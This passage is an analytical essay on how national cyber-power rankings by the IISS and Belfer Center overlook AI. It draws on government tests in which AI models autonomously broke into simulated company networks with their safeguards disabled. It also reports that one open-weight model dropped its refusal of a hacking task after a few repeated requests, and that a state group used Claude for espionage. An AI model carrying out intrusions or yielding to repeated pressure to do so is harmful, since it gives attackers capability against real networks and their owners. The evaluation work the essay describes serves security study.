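The IISS published a second volume in 2023, covering Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None reached the first tier, but Germany and the Netherlands were the strongest, helped by their place in the digital economy and by partnerships that made up for gaps in intelligence and offence. The volume did not reassess the United States or China, so Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's summary that it found the United States "remains the world leader" is based on the 2021 result and the failure of these ten countries to match it.

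The IISS praised the security practices of Estonia and Singapore as exemplary but declined to call either country a world leader, because it considered their intelligence capabilities modest and their technology industries and workforces too small. Industry and intelligence also weighed heavily in the comparison between the United States and China, and good security alone appears to count for less than either.

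In October 2024, the IISS released a trial version of its Cyber Power Matrix, with a full launch planned for 2025. The online platform tracks what states have done since 2001 to influence cyberspace, from laying undersea cables to hacking. Virpratap Vikram Singh, a research fellow at the IISS, told Naicker that the institute would update it regularly as states' capabilities and policies changed. Regular updates could eventually address the complaint about snapshots. But as Singh describes it, the Matrix records activity and does not sort states into new tiers, so the IISS's ranking of the United States above China still dates from 2021.

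## How the rankings treat AI, and what direct tests show

AI counted for very little in either ranking. None of the capability indicators in either edition of the Belfer index measures it. The closest are patents, leading technology firms and high-tech exports. This omission was normal when the second edition came out in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But people still cite both rankings, and in tests, AI models can now break into a well-protected company network without human help.

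### Patents, companies and exports as substitutes

Patents cover everything from batteries to drugs, and applying for one requires publishing how the invention works, which AI companies often prefer not to do. A count of the world's top 100 technology firms mostly captures large, established businesses. It would probably have missed OpenAI in 2022 and would probably miss a startup like Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. High-tech export figures usually cover physical goods such as aircraft, medicines and computers. A phone assembled in China for export adds to China's total even if its design and software are American, but a foreign customer's subscription to an American AI model doesn't add to the US total.

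These errors probably favour the United States in company counts and China in export figures, so it isn't obvious in which direction to correct the Belfer result.

Adding AI as one more indicator would not have changed much either, because the index averages the indicators for each objective. As the tenth indicator for an objective, AI would have given the world leader only 10 points out of 100 more than a country with no AI at all, and it would have made much less difference between the United States and China. Voo and colleagues expected to revise their indicators as people learned more about what contributes to cyber power. But an average is a poor way to represent a technology that could make several of the other indicators less meaningful.

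None of the IISS's seven categories was specifically for AI, although AI could have fallen under several, most obviously digital industry. News reports on the study explained the two countries' tiers mainly by industry, intelligence and network security. Slashdot's *China's Cyber Power At Least a Decade Behind the US, Study Finds*, which summarises a Nikkei article, quotes Greg Austin blaming the media for an "exaggerated" view of Chinese cyber power. Austin thought reporters had paid too much attention to good news, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI, and too little to its poor record in training cybersecurity professionals.

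This was fair in 2021, because an ambition is not a capability. But Austin's argument relies on a shortage of skilled people, and AI might make that shortage less important.

### A forecast with an exception for AI

Williams (2021), in *Evaluating China's Road to Cyber Super Power*, considered early on whether AI could upset the rankings. The paper comes from Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory best known for designing nuclear weapons, and appeared five months after the IISS study. It cites both rankings as evidence that popular accounts exaggerate Chinese cyber power. (It also says that both put China in a "second tier", which is true only of the IISS, since the Belfer index has no tiers.)

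Williams expected the United States to stay ahead for the next five to ten years and China to become a peer in the long term. But advances in AI, quantum computing and 5G mobile networks "could quickly erase" the American advantage, and China might catch up much sooner because its government was investing heavily in AI. Williams thought the United States could protect its lead by bringing private companies' AI and security technology into government.

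The forecast is hard to prove wrong because Williams concludes that the United States will keep its advantages until 2034 but concedes that "galloping innovation may reverse this condition". Williams also says little about how AI would help China in particular, when American companies were investing in it too.

China had far too few cybersecurity workers, and a new national training centre in Wuhan would add only 2,500 graduates a year. The Chinese military and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had trouble recruiting because private companies paid better and many candidates disliked military culture.

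If AI can do the work of skilled hackers and defenders, a country that is short of them gains more than one that has plenty. Williams doesn't make this connection, but it is probably the best argument that AI would narrow the gap. It depends on whether AI can replace experts and whether China would have models good enough to do it, neither of which anyone could test in 2021.

### What AI models can do to a network

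Much of the evidence on whether AI can replace experts comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attack or defence. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. It requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

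AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had no planted route through the network for models to find, unlike The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, following many of the practices experts recommend to real companies, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

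| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also did things AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges, such as forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building or repairing their own tools.

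Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same results. The network had no active defenders watching for intruders and trying to stop them. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

The missing safeguards matter least for a comparison of states, since a government with its own model could switch them off too. The lack of defenders matters more, because military networks and large power companies usually have people monitoring them, and Zero Energy provides little evidence about how well the models would do against such defenders.

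Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also found a large improvement on its FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on tasks it classes as easy rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any tasks in the top class, "Elite".

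OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The pace of change in AI is a problem for any ranking that comes out every few years. AISI measures progress partly by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a person. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months.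 Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

The 2022 Belfer index includes the number of military cyber staff, and the IISS cited a shortage of professionals as a weakness for China. If a model can break into a hardened network for $168, both measures become weaker guides to what a state can do.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are improving quickly too. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning its parameters are published and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not add to what hackers could already do with free models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how the model did on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

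| Chinese model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the score by less than ten points, while the other changes since K3 raised it by far more. A likely reason is that a model that is good at programming is also good at finding mistakes in programs, even if it hasn't been trained on examples of hacking. The table also suggests that public models don't show everything China has. Moonshot trained a version that scored 90.5% and chose not to release it. American companies also hold back strong models.

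These scores can't be compared with the Zero Energy results because the tests are different. Moonshot itself says that K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers. The best source for a comparison on a common scale is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026. The institute gave open and closed models the same tests, paired those that performed about equally well, and measured the gap as the difference between their release dates.

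AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from those suitable for novices to those for people with more than ten years' experience. On these, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The upper figure comes from the cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than poor hacking.

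The test compared open models with closed ones, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between countries. It is still a fairly good guide because the open models tested were Chinese and the closed ones American. It could overstate the gap if Chinese companies or government agencies have better models that they keep private. AISI also warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and the Astra models have since made another.

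A lag of a few months can make a big difference when progress is this fast. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one that is 7 months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. But the Chinese models cost much less to run. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did clearly worse than the other two on The Last Ones, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6, which may make up for the weaker performance.

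Other estimates vary more widely. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with comparable cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. A gap of under a year would still fit the IISS's ten-year forecast, which did not specify the size of the American lead.

American restrictions on technology exports may affect how long the gap lasts. According to Constantin, the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, the restrictions have been less effective than the US government hoped.

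### Why a lead in models is not a lead in state power

American companies make the best AI models, but other governments can use them. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude for espionage. An index that counted Claude toward American cyber power would therefore also need to account for China's use of it.

Open weights have the same effect in the other direction. When a Chinese company publishes a model, the American, Iranian and North Korean governments can all download it, and the company can't take it back. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models that anyone can download. Safeguards are little obstacle, since AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times. Hardware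 is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and few organisations could run a model of that size at scale, so although open models help every state, rich states benefit most.

How well a government uses AI models is mostly secret. Voo and colleagues write that their scores assume a government can use its country's capabilities effectively or at least benefits from them. That assumption matters a great deal for AI, because private companies build the leading models. *Red Lines* argues that the Communist Party erases the boundary between state, military and private sector, which would give Beijing easier access to Chinese models than Washington has to American ones.

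However, access to AI does not show how much a military uses it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the Chinese military has integrated AI into its forces. Speakers at a Singapore workshop, summarised in RSIS's *AI and Regional Security Workshop* (2026), expected AI to help the Chinese military with cyber operations and intelligence analysis, but stressed that technology alone doesn't guarantee effectiveness on the battlefield. In 2021, Williams described the military's cyber force and the Ministry of State Security working at cross purposes, with no clear way to coordinate their operations, and better AI models would not fix that problem.

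Defenders gain from AI as well. AISI spent two weeks using various models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own research platform, and found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A defender can run the same search as an attacker and then fix what it finds. Defenders with early access to the best closed models also have some months to prepare before similar abilities become freely available.

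It is hard to tell whether automated cyber defence helps the United States or China more. The IISS considered weak network security one of China's main shortcomings, so China has more to gain from cheap, automated defence. The United States has more connected systems to protect, and probably better models to protect them with. Much depends on how quickly companies and agencies repair the flaws that AI finds, which is a matter of budgets and management. Volt Typhoon's long presence in American infrastructure networks suggests that the United States could do this much better.

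### Newer indices that score AI

Booz Allen Hamilton, the consulting firm that sponsored the Economist Intelligence Unit's ranking in 2011, now has its own index, *The Offensive Frontier*, which scores AI models rather than countries. One part of the score measures how well a model finds flaws in real software without seeing the source code, and the other measures how far it gets through the stages of an attack on a live network. Booz Allen bases the scores on records of what the model did, such as network traffic, and ignores the model's own account of its success.

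This is a more direct measurement than anything in the Belfer index, but it goes out of date quickly. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes that Booz Allen's index left out OpenAI's Astra, which reached OpenAI's "Critical" level in the same week. It also notes that Booz Allen sells the kind of protection its findings recommend.

The Belfer Center returned to ranking countries in June 2025 with its Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, which covers AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. The United States ranks first in AI and China second. The index compares national strength in each technology, so a country's AI score reflects its research and industry in general and does not measure what its government can do with AI on someone else's network.
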